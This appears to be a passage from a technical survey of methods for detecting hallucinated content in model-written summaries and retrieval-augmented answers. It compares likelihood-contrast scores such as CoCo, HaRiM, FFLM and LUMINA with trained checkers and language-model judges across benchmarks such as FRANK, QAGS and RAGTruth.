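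| Group | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a statement | wrong action | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| | wrong person or thing | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| | wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Between statements | wrong reference | "They" expect a delay, but nobody has been named. |
| | wrong link | The trials came before the DNA sequencing. |
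| Unverifiable content | outside information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| | meaningless grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

These groups only roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic errors, since the last group includes garbled sentences as well as invented facts. The most common errors were wrong entities (people or things) and wrong references in the CNN/DailyMail summaries, and outside information and wrong entities in XSum. BART and BERTSum, the strongest systems on CNN/DailyMail, made fewer errors within single statements, so errors between statements made up a larger share of their errors.

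Results by error type are less certain than overall results because the annotators agreed only moderately on the type labels. Even for sentences that all three considered wrong, Fleiss' kappa was 0.39.

### Results by type of error

Jia and colleagues tested the three parts of FFLM on these groups. Part A is the summary's gain from the source, part B is the source's gain from the summary, and part C is CoP's term. For each group, they mixed 50 faulty summaries from CNN/DailyMail, or 10 from XSum, with the faithful ones, then averaged Spearman correlations over ten repetitions.

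Parts A and B, which subtract an unconditional probability, did better on unverifiable content than on the other two groups. Part C did better on errors inside or between statements. This makes sense because the source can make even a misused name much more likely. Part C still captured errors best overall, so the pattern doesn't mean that A and B are better at detecting invented details. Adding A and B to C improved results for unverifiable content and errors inside statements, but not for errors between statements.

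For errors between statements, part C's correlation was 0.142 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.417 on XSum. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to CNN/DailyMail's longer summaries, which allow more varied errors of this kind. But Pagnoni and colleagues say XSum has no such errors, because its summaries are single sentences. The XSum figure may therefore depend on a few labels that only a minority of annotators gave.

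The two correlations also have different maximums. When labels are yes-or-no and a share f of the summaries is faulty, even a perfect detector reaches a Spearman correlation of only √(3f(1 − f)). This maximum is about 0.43 for CNN/DailyMail, where roughly 710 summaries were faithful, and 0.54 for XSum, where roughly 80 were.

She and colleagues compared CoP with the plain likelihood on three types of error in FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries. They also tried giving the model extra text in the second pass. For wrong entities, they added a list of the summary's entities. For wrong references, they wrote the name that each pronoun stood for after the pronoun. In both cases, they also doubled the weight of the relevant tokens. These are the Pearson correlations:

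| Score | Wrong entity | Outside information | Wrong reference (summaries with pronouns only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.293 |
| CoP | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.348 |
| CoP with extra text | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.355 |

CoP's advantage over BARTScore is about 0.05 for outside information and wrong references, but less than 0.01 for wrong entities. The entity list was designed for wrong entities, but it helped more with outside information. She et al. suggest that a summarizer that misunderstands an article's entities is also more likely to add outside information. Another possible reason is that much outside information consists of names, whose tokens the modified score counts twice.

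Other kinds of detector have different strengths. Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and measured how much each detector's correlation fell. The correlation for FactCC, a trained consistency classifier, depended most on errors within statements, and FactCC was almost useless for errors in how statements connect. DAE, which checks grammatical relations, was the best at detecting those.

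### Changing one fact in a human-written summary

A more direct test is to insert an error into a summary and see how far its score falls. Son and colleagues did this with the human-written summaries of six CNN/DailyMail articles. In one version, they replaced a name or other term with a wrong one from the same article. In another, they inserted a negation. They also scored a summary written by the scoring model itself. These are the HaRiM+ scores, where higher is better:

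| Article | Human summary | Wrong name or term | Negation | Model's own summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester City's defeat | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.53 | 3.70 |
| A boy's trick shot | 3.74 | 3.79 | 3.39 | 4.59 |
| Spain's defeat by Holland | 2.71 | 2.40 | 2.38 | 3.73 |
| Obesity and army recruitment | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 5.06 |
| Exercise and the brain | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| A law professor's email | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 5.12 |

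Eleven of the twelve changes lowered the score. On average, a wrong name or term lowered it by 0.14 points and a negation by 0.28. But the model's own summaries scored 2.06 points higher than the human ones, about 15 times the effect of a wrong name or term. The test shows that HaRiM+ usually gives a lower score to the worse of two nearly identical summaries. In practice, a user has only one version, and its wording affects the score far more than a single false statement does.

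Only one change raised the score, and it is consistent with the method's weakness on names that appear in the source. The article describes how nine-year-old Frankie Franz copied a trick shot by the footballer Martin Montoya. The altered summary falsely says that Montoya watched the shot, but the article makes his name likely.

Some of the gap between human and model summaries comes from the human ones. The human-written summary of Manchester City's defeat ends with an invitation to click for more club news, which no summarizer could infer from the article. But the model's summaries also contain errors. For the same match, the model wrote that Yaya Toure was left on the bench, although the article says he brought his team back into the game. In its summary of Spain's defeat, it wrote "a third straight friendly victory" instead of "defeat", the word used in the article. Both model summaries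 scored at least a point higher than the correct human-written ones.

HaRiM+ did better on older systems' summaries. Four summaries that annotators had rated completely unfaithful scored below the human-written summary of the same article, though one of them by only 0.04. Two summaries that annotators had rated fully faithful scored above it.

### Comparisons with the plain likelihood

Published comparisons differ on whether subtracting a baseline helps. In She and colleagues' results, CoCo scores far below BARTScore on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS (0.588 against 0.714) and slightly above it on the XSum part (0.241 against 0.227). Subtraction seems to hurt on CNN/DailyMail and make almost no difference on XSum.

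But the CoCo figures are identical to those Xie and colleagues had published, while She and colleagues computed BARTScore themselves, so differences in the model or code could explain the gap. BARTScore's results also vary between papers.

Jia and colleagues make a fairer comparison because they base all the scores on BART, apparently the same version. HaRiM here is the risk score without the added log probability, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

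| Score | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | SummEval | FRANK, XSum | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.561 | 0.673 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.080 |
| CoP | 0.561 | 0.730 | 0.236 | 0.228 | 0.266 |
| HaRiM | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| CoCo, sentence masks | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.394 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| CoCo, whole document masked | 0.599 | 0.716 | 0.391 | 0.185 | 0.221 |

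CoCo beats BARTScore on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, and on all five datasets when the whole document is masked. BARTScore's low result on the XSum part of QAGS exaggerates CoCo's gains there, since She et al. got a higher result, 0.227, with a version of BART also trained on CNN/DailyMail.

The table doesn't prove that subtraction causes the improvement, because CoCo and HaRiM also use raw probabilities instead of logarithms. On SummEval, the scores with raw probabilities reach 0.39 to 0.43, while the two with logarithms reach about 0.24. CoP is in the lower group even though it also uses subtraction. Raw probabilities, which are less sensitive to single unlikely words, may therefore explain more of the gain on SummEval than subtraction does. Testing this would require the average raw conditional probability without subtraction, which the table doesn't include.

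Son and colleagues compared the log probability, HaRiM and their combination, HaRiM+, on SummEval. Their figures are Kendall correlations averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so they don't measure hallucination alone:

| Scoring model | Log probability | HaRiM | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.238 | 0.279 | 0.265 |
| The same, also trained on paraphrases | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.275 |
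| BRIO | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.265 |

HaRiM alone is the best of the three scores with the first model and the worst with the other two models. On consistency alone, the first model's log probability had a correlation of 0.197, and its HaRiM+ score had a correlation of 0.251. That gain is clearer than those on FRANK and QAGS. But without the unconditional probability, HaRiM would be (1 − pₜ)², which might have produced much of the same gain. Son and colleagues write that the unconditional probability helps considerably, but they report no correlation for a version without it.

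### How much is copying?

A much simpler score does well on some of these sets. Son and colleagues counted the four-word sequences in each summary that don't occur in the article, then divided by the number of four-word sequences in the article. Fewer new sequences meant a better score. Its Pearson correlation was 0.600 on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, slightly above CoCo's original result. On SummEval, its correlation was 0.280, compared with 0.249 for BARTScore. On the two XSum sets, it was only about 0.1.

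A likelihood score can therefore do well on CNN/DailyMail largely by recognizing copied text. In QAGS, a single system wrote all the CNN/DailyMail summaries, so differences in copying there don't simply reflect which system wrote the summary.

FRANK includes summaries from several systems, and researchers disagree about whether to correct for which system wrote each one. Pagnoni and colleagues recommend the correction, but Son and colleagues decided against it, arguing that the human rating and the automatic score both depend only on the text, so which system wrote it is irrelevant. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the ratings in the test set. But a score could reproduce them by distinguishing good systems from bad ones, which doesn't help a user who wants to find the errors of a single summarizer.

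### What each part of FFLM contributes

Jia and colleagues also tested the parts of FFLM separately, with LLaMA 7B as the scoring model. Part A comes closest to the original idea of comparing a summary's probabilities with and without the source. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Parts used | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | SummEval | FRANK, XSum | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
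| A: summary's gain from the source | 0.320 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.200 | 0.209 |
| B: source's gain from the summary | 0.344 | 0.277 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.048 |
| C: CoP's term | 0.599 | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| A and C | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.544 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| All three | 0.622 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.283 |

On the CNN/DailyMail subset of QAGS, part A performs much worse than part C, and adding it to C makes the result worse. On XSum, A and C perform similarly, and combining them works better than using either alone.

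The table has no row for LLaMA's plain likelihood, so it doesn't directly test the subtraction. Part C is a reasonable substitute because it is close to a plain likelihood when the model copies well. If we use it that way, subtracting the unconditional log probability hurts when summaries copy heavily but adds some information when they reword a lot.

The gain on the XSum part of QAGS is about what one would expect from two unrelated sources of information. There, A and C have a correlation of −0.062 with each other. If they are put on the same scale and added, their combined correlation with human judgment should be:

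(0.209 + 0.194) / √(2 − 2 × 0.062) = 0.29

This matches the reported result. The gain is uncertain because the set is small, and on the larger FRANK set the gain over part C alone was only 0.036.

The results for yes-or-no labels follow the same pattern. On XSumFaith, part A alone had a balanced accuracy of 60.5 percent, compared with 53.5 for part C and 58.9 for all of FFLM. On the FactCC set, which comes from CNN/DailyMail, part A reached 55.8 percent and part C 79.0. Error types may explain the difference between collections. Outside information is the most common error in XSum, and part A detects unverifiable content better than other kinds of error.

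### Why CoCo works and part A doesn't

CoCo and part A both compare the summary's probabilities with and without source information. But on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS, CoCo scored 0.588 in its original paper and 0.717 in the later test, while part A scored 0.119. The two methods differ in at least four ways.

CoCo usually masks only part of the source, while part A removes all of it. This difference can't explain the gap, because Xie and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both found that CoCo did almost as well with the whole document masked.

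CoCo uses a model trained to write summaries, while part A uses a general language model. The available tests suggest that this difference matters little on this set. When Jia and colleagues replaced BART with LLaMA, HaRiM rose from 0.674 to 0.686 and CoP from 0.730 to 0.743. But they did not run part A with BART, so the log ratio might respond differently.

CoCo subtracts raw probabilities, while part A subtracts their logarithms. Jia and colleagues removed the logarithms only from the complete FFLM, whose correlation on this set then fell from 0.723 to 0.692. Son and colleagues found that taking the logarithm of the difference didn't help HaRiM. Neither test measured how part A alone would perform with raw probabilities.

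**Key tokens.** CoCo averages only over words such as nouns and verbs, while part A includes every token. Neither paper compares the two choices within the same score. Son and colleagues found that giving more weight to distinctive words worsened HaRiM's results, but HaRiM uses a different formula.

The logarithms and the choice of tokens are therefore the most likely causes, though the evidence is indirect. The two could work together when a summary copies from the source. The conditional probability pₜ is then close to 1, so the log ratio is near its maximum of −log qₜ, which depends only on how hard the word is to guess without the source.

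For example, take the report on the fire at Mina Kaur's bakery again and suppose that it gives no cause for the fire. The numbers are invented:

| Token | With source | Without source | Log probability | Log ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "closed" (correct) | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| "Kaur" (used correctly) | 0.95 | 0.0003 | −0.05 | 8.06 | 0.95 |
| "arson" (unsupported) | 0.02 | 0.001 | −3.91 | 3.00 | 0.02 |

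The plain log probability and the difference both separate the two correct words from "arson". The log ratio ranks "arson" above "closed" and gives the two correct words very different scores. In a collection where most words are copied, this variation among correct words could easily hide the few errors.

Restricting the average to key tokens brings the difference even closer to a plain likelihood. Most nouns and names have a low unconditional probability qₜ, so pₜ − qₜ is close to pₜ. CoCo may therefore work well partly because its subtraction changes so little. One could test this by running both scores with the same model, with and without logarithms and with and without the minor words, and comparing each version with its own conditional probability.

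### Detectors that label each word

Averaging over a whole summary hides many errors, but using only the worst tokens does not solve the problem. On FRANK's CNN/DailyMail summaries, Son and colleagues found that HaRiM's Pearson correlation was 0.50 when they averaged over all tokens and 0.06 when they used only the top five token scores. A correct but unusual word can have as high a risk score as an error.

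Another approach is to train a model to label words directly. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) created training examples by deleting words from human-written summaries and having BART fill the gaps without access to the article. They labeled the words BART changed as hallucinations, then trained a classifier to use the article to find those words.

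She and colleagues compared this classifier with CoP and BARTScore on the XSumFaith summaries from four systems. These are the average F1 scores:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Flag words absent from the article | 55.1 |
| Flag words with no synonym in the article | 58.8 |
| BARTScore | 58.9 |
| CoP | 63.5 |
| Trained classifier | 63.6 |

The plain likelihood does no better than a synonym dictionary, while CoP matches the trained classifier without any training of its own. But all these scores are less impressive than they look, because 38 to 53 percent of the tokens in these summaries are hallucinated, and when errors are this common, a detector can get a high F1 by flagging many tokens. Flagging every token would give an average F1 of 62.6. Zhou and colleagues' classifier does identify hallucinated tokens better than chance, since its precision is higher than the share of tokens that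 are hallucinated.

Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, built a detector from signals that BART already produces while writing a summary, so it needs no second pass. BART's attention weights show which parts of the article it is copying from. The detector uses these weights to match the summary with the article, then scores each sentence by the share of its tokens that have a match. For unmatched tokens, it also uses the entropy at the start of each segment, where BART tends to be least certain.

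They tested it on BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, where hallucinations are rare. In the FRANK articles, only 57 of 15,700 words were hallucinated. They also labeled 150 sentences chosen as likely to contain errors, in which 299 of 2,100 words were hallucinated. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly equal to the share of hallucinated words for random guessing:

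| Error type | FRANK | Chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 0.349 | 0.344 |
| Intrinsic | 0.012 | 0.052 |

The detector finds some extrinsic errors but almost no intrinsic ones. The other methods compared also did poorly on intrinsic errors; the best, DAE, scored 0.072 on the chosen sentences. Marfurt and Henderson did not test a score that subtracts an unconditional probability.

Intrinsic errors are hard to detect with this method because they often consist of words copied from the source. In FRANK, 84 percent of the intrinsically hallucinated words were in passages that matched the article, compared with 12 percent of the extrinsic ones. One summary said the boxer Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion in Ohio". Those words came from the article, but the house was abandoned only after he had left. Marfurt and Henderson tried to detect such false combinations by measuring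 how strongly BART's encoder linked the copied passages, but this worked barely better than flagging every word.

More recent work still uses the plain likelihood. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) includes BARTScore among its metrics, along with AlignScore and FactCC. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests how BARTScore and other metrics respond to seven kinds of rewriting that preserve a summary's meaning. The same test would be useful for the subtractive scores, which can also penalize a correct synonym.

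## Large language models with and without the document in the prompt

To get both probabilities, Filippova trained two models, and Xie and colleagues masked parts of the document. With a large language model, it is enough to edit the prompt. The model scores a finished summary by forced decoding with the document in the prompt, then scores the same summary again after the document has been deleted. For a sentence s with |s| tokens, an instruction r such as "Summarize this article" and a document x, the score is:

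gap(s) = (1/|s|) × Σ [log p(yₜ | r, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | r, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)], summed over the tokens of s

This is the average log ratio for one sentence, with the instruction kept in both prompts. The method works on any text written from documents, so many recent tests use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

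The prompt without the document is slightly odd, because a chat model asked to summarize a missing article would normally ask for the article. The opening words of any summary are therefore unlikely under this prompt, and their log ratios are probably too high whether or not the words are right. This should affect later tokens less, because by then the text is clearly a summary.

### Facts the model learned in training

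Stored knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose a news report describes how Argentina beat France in the final of the 2022 World Cup but doesn't name the stadium. A summary says that Argentina "beat France at the Lusail Stadium". Both details are true, but only the first is in the report. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Token | Training data of the scoring model | With report | Without report | Log ratio |
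|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" (supported) | up to 2023 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| "Lusail" (true but unsupported) | up to 2023 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| "France" (supported) | up to 2021 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.29 |

The newer model has learned the result, so adding the report barely raises the probability of "France", and the word looks as unsupported as "Lusail". The older model is much more likely to predict "France" with the report than without it, so the word gets a high score. A faithful summary of a famous event can therefore score lower than a faithful summary of an obscure one.

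A low score also doesn't mean the model ignored the document. Suppose France lost the match, but a misprint in the report says Brazil did. A model that follows the report will name Brazil as the loser, while one that ignores it will name France. If the report is correct, both will write "France" and may have a log ratio near zero. Their outputs differ only when the document contradicts what the models have learned.

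Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, created such contradictions on purpose. They had language models answer questions from retrieved passages and looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked again. The model had used the passages if its new answer contained the false number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

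Models usually use the document even when they can answer without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them (87 percent). *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that four of its five models followed the supplied text in 94 to 99 percent of cases, even when they were highly certain of a competing fact.

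Abbas and colleagues also tested which scores could identify the answers that came from memory, which made up 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims, depending on the model. The change in the number's log probability when the passages were removed had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.86. But on five of the six models, the log probability without the passages did about as well, and the log probability with the passages was close to chance. (The sixth model had only six answers from memory.) The change therefore mostly measured how likely the model was to produce the number without the passages.

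Comparing probabilities with and without the passages worked worst on claims the model could already have made without them, where it was most needed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best signal was the change in entropy at the number, with an AUROC of 0.78 overall, 0.65 on these claims and 0.81 on the rest. The signal also weakened with size within the Qwen family, from 0.83 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.74 at 14 billion, perhaps because larger models have learned more facts.

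An answer from memory can be correct and agree with the document, so this experiment doesn't measure hallucination. It does suggest using a scoring model whose training data ended before the events in the document, though Abbas and colleagues didn't test this precaution.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) is the closest test of the contrast as a hallucination detector. The main dataset is 600 responses sampled from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, texts written from data, and answers to questions, in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 4,191 sentences, 534 contained hallucinations. Bouke scored the sentences with six models, none of which had written the responses.

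The study also reports perplexity given the document, which ranks sentences in the same order as their average conditional log probability. It therefore compares the plain likelihood with the same likelihood after subtraction, using the same model and text. These are the AUROC values:

| Scoring model | Plain likelihood | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.602 | 0.717 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.597 | 0.717 |
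| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.666 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.626 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.657 | 0.745 |

Subtraction helped with every model, by 0.06 to 0.12. This is the clearest evidence in its favor so far, and it contrasts with the poor results of FFLM's part A on CNN/DailyMail. But the figures pool three kinds of text, and some may be harder to predict than others even when every sentence is correct. Part of the improvement could come from subtraction evening out those differences. The size of the scoring model mattered little.

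Scoring single sentences also worked better than giving every sentence the average score of its whole response. That average is essentially the score used by ConSens, a detector that divides an answer's perplexity without the document by its perplexity with it. With the 14-billion-parameter scorer, scoring single sentences raised AUROC from 0.690 to 0.745 on RAGTruth and from 0.668 to 0.700 on TofuEval, a collection of meeting summaries.

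Bouke used the lowest sentence score to find responses with at least one unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, this gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for the average score. On TofuEval, the lowest score reached 0.697 and the average 0.608. But when Son and colleagues kept only the worst tokens of a summary, HaRiM's correlation with human judgment fell sharply. A sentence seems to be long enough to keep one unusual word from dominating the score, while still being short enough for an error to affect it noticeably.

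Bouke also trained a small classifier on the gap, several related measures, perplexity and sentence length. It detected invented content (0.770) and contradictions (0.777) about equally well. In the FFLM tests, the scores that subtract an unconditional probability did better on unverifiable content than on other errors. Bouke's classifier includes perplexity, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

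Some of those measures come from removing one part of the document at a time. Bouke split each document into five chunks and recorded which chunk lowered a sentence's probability most when removed. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that this chunk fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5 percent of cases. A reviewer could use this method to find the relevant passage. But if two chunks contain the same fact, removing either one changes the probability little, much as CoCo's small masks left other clues in the article.

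The gap was weakest on RAGBench, a collection of short answers to questions, where its AUROC was 0.603. Bouke's explanation is that the scoring model could often produce a correct answer from memory. RAGBench also had the longest documents, and Bouke had to shorten about a quarter of them, so some of the supporting text may have been missing.

### Comparing all the possible next words

The gap uses only the probability of the token that appears in the text. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, instead compare the model's predictions over many possible tokens. They also replace the documents with random ones, taken from another example, so the model never receives an empty prompt. Their score for a token is:

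risk = λ × I − (1 − λ) × E

E measures how much the documents influence the prediction, and I measures how much the model relies on stored knowledge. The weight λ is 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues calculate E with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. With the version they chose, and probabilities that add up to 1, it reduces to a simple distance:

E = ½ × ‖μ − μ′‖²

A language model represents each token as a vector. Here μ is the average of these vectors after they are scaled to equal length, weighted by the probabilities the model predicts with the real documents. The same average with the random documents is μ′. If the documents don't change the prediction, E is zero.

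E could miss important changes because it depends on how similar the tokens' vectors are. If a document shifts the prediction from "Monday" to "Tuesday", E may stay small because the vectors for two weekdays are usually similar, even though the change is important. Like the persuasion score, E also measures only the size of the change, not its direction. In Bouke's study, two other measures that compare whole distributions had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.61, lower than the gap's and slightly lower than the plain likelihood's.

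Yeh and colleagues calculate I by converting the model's state after each layer into token probabilities. At each layer, they measure how far the probability of the eventual top token is from its final value, and they give later layers more weight. They assume that a prediction that forms in later layers relies more on stored knowledge. In support of this, the value of I was higher when models answered without documents than with them.

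These are the AUROC values on RAGTruth, where each model scored its own responses:

| Model | Plain likelihood | Entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.510 | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.454 | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.713 | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.620 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |

ReDeEP, by Sun and colleagues, also estimates reliance on documents and on stored knowledge, but it does so from the model's internal states without removing anything. LUMINA clearly outperforms it on the two Llama 2 models and roughly matches it on the others. Plain likelihood is a weak baseline here because models assign high probability to their own words. Entropy is a stronger baseline and scores within 0.01 of LUMINA on Mistral 7B. Since LUMINA also includes I, its results don't show how well the comparison of documents works alone. Yeh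 and colleagues found that combining the two parts worked better than using either alone for every model.

LUMINA has trouble detecting hallucinations in summaries. GPT-5 classified the causes of 50 missed hallucinations and attributed 64 percent to LUMINA's generally low risk scores for summaries. In a mostly faithful summary, a single false statement has little effect on the average score. Bouke addresses this problem by scoring individual sentences.

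The choice of random documents hardly affected the results, but including a document at all may matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that, in over 60 percent of cases, models given an irrelevant passage dropped an answer they had previously got right. A random document may therefore suppress stored facts that a model would use with an empty prompt. That would lower the baseline probability of known facts and reduce the problem with "France", though nobody seems to have tested this for hallucination detection.

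Another problem is that a second mention of a name looks unsupported, because the model can predict it from the first mention without the document. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by tracing how information from the documents reaches a token through earlier tokens. They also smooth the labels, because hallucinations tend to span several tokens. Both steps improved detection of hallucinated tokens in tests with three language models.

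### Using the log ratio to choose words

Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) in *Trusting Your Evidence*, uses the same log ratio while the model is writing. It scores each candidate word by its log probability with the document plus α times its log ratio, which favors words that the document makes more likely. Unlike van der Poel and colleagues, Shi and colleagues apply the adjustment at every token, not only when the model is uncertain. Compared with random sampling, the adjustment with α = 0.5 raised LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, a learned factuality metric, from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Liu and colleagues, who had found low probabilities at the start of hallucinations, tested it in Flan-T5 with both greedy decoding and random sampling. With greedy decoding, AlignScore on XSum fell from 0.723 to 0.694 and FactCC from 0.485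 to 0.383, and both also fell on the other two news collections. With random sampling, AlignScore on XSum rose from 0.545 to 0.621, still well below ordinary greedy decoding, so some of the original gain may have come from making the sampling less random. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that the adjustment can also overturn correct answers. One model correctly named Michael Gambon as the actor who took over the role of Dumbledore, but switched to Richard Harris, the first actor, when given a passage that confirmed Gambon. The stored-knowledge problem may explain this, since the passage could hardly make "Gambon" more likely. Tao and Agrawal's alternative usually picks either the prediction with the document or the one without it. It mixes the two for only 1 to 2 percent of tokens, and gave better results overall than always mixing them.

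### Trained checkers and language-model judges

Bouke ran the contrast and its rivals on the same sentences. MiniCheck is a model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. The judge is a language model with 14 billion parameters, which receives the document and a sentence and answers whether the document supports it. These are the AUROC values, using the better version of each rival:

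| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Classifier with the gap and other measures | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge performs best on all three collections. Its lead over the gap is widest on TofuEval, the only collection made up entirely of summaries, where even the ordinary entailment model does slightly better than the gap.

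The contrast could still be useful if it caught errors that the other methods miss. Adding Bouke's measures to the weaker checkers raised their AUROC on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07. But they did not improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that reads the whole document. On TofuEval, adding them lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851.

Comparing token probabilities with and without the document is better than an entailment model at telling whether an answer came from memory. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, these token-level contrasts had an average AUROC of 0.79, while the entailment model was at chance (0.51). An entailment model checks whether a passage supports a claim, and a passage can support a claim that came from memory. However, at most 45 percent of the claims the contrast flagged came from memory, so Abbas and colleagues considered it too inaccurate to act on.

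All these comparisons use text from fairly old models. The responses in RAGTruth come from Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and TofuEval dates from 2024. There seems to be no published test of a contrast score against human labels on summaries by models from 2025 or 2026. These newer models have learned more facts and probably make fewer errors in their summaries, so the older results may not apply to them.

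Researchers tend to check recent summaries with other tools. *Faithful by Design* (2026), for example, collected 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a small entailment model to calculate the share of sentences that followed from the trial record.

Others use a language model to grade faithfulness. In *TrueBrief* (2026), one such score averaged 0.97 for 651 RAGTruth summaries without hallucinations and 0.81 for 185 summaries with them. At least three-quarters of the summaries without hallucinations had a perfect score, while at least three-quarters of those with hallucinations scored 0.88 or less. Flagging every summary that scored below perfect would give a balanced accuracy of at least 75 percent on this set.

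*Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some language models used as judges systematically mark too many errors and others too few. AUROC doesn't reflect this bias because it depends only on the ranking. A user who needs a yes-or-no answer should therefore first check a judge's error rate on a labeled sample.

### Cost and access

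Computing the gap takes two passes through the scoring model and generates no text. With the smallest scorer, Bouke estimated that this takes 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, about one forty-seventh of the judge's 20,376 billion. MiniCheck needed 717 billion, less than twice as many as the gap, and its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.831, against 0.717 for the gap with the smallest scorer. The gap's remaining advantage is that it needs no model trained on labeled examples of supported and unsupported claims.

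Bouke's classifier takes far more computation than calculating the gap alone, because it also needs a pass for each removed chunk. With the largest scorer, it took 17,897 billion operations per sentence, nearly as many as the judge. LUMINA needs two passes and took less than a second per response on one Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI.

Limited access to token probabilities is a harder constraint than cost. Abbas and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that closed frontier models don't provide the token probabilities their method requires. Tao and Agrawal could not run contrastive decoding on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 for the same reason. A service that returns probabilities only for text it generates isn't enough either, because forced decoding requires probabilities for text the user supplies.

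A user can still score a commercial model's output with an open model. Bouke did this throughout, and Yeh and colleagues used small open models to detect hallucinations in responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The score then measures how much the document helps the open model predict the text, so it can't establish whether the commercial model used the document.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent detector errors are due to wrong labels in the benchmark. Yeh and colleagues found that RAGTruth's annotators had overlooked invented details, such as a restaurant's menu, in some responses and marked a correct paraphrase as a hallucination in others. GPT-5 attributed 32 percent of 50 false alarms and 16 percent of 50 misses to wrong labels. These rates can't be applied to the whole collection, because wrong labels are more common among cases where a good detector and the annotators disagree. GPT-5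 may also have misjudged some cases.

Another problem is that automatic labels can differ from human ones. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people check 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual errors. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 300 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Word overlap, an entailment model and seven language-model judges all matched the human labels much less closely.

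Many of the automatic errors were correct answers labeled as hallucinations because they included a true detail missing from the short reference answer. Asking the judges about factual correctness instead of agreement with the reference reduced these errors in most cases. For summaries, asking only whether a statement is true would cause the opposite mistake. A judge would accept "Lusail", although the report never mentions the stadium.

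Even labels from a controlled experiment can be wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced numbers in the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then say "2029", and a model that took "2016" from the title appeared to have answered from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory.

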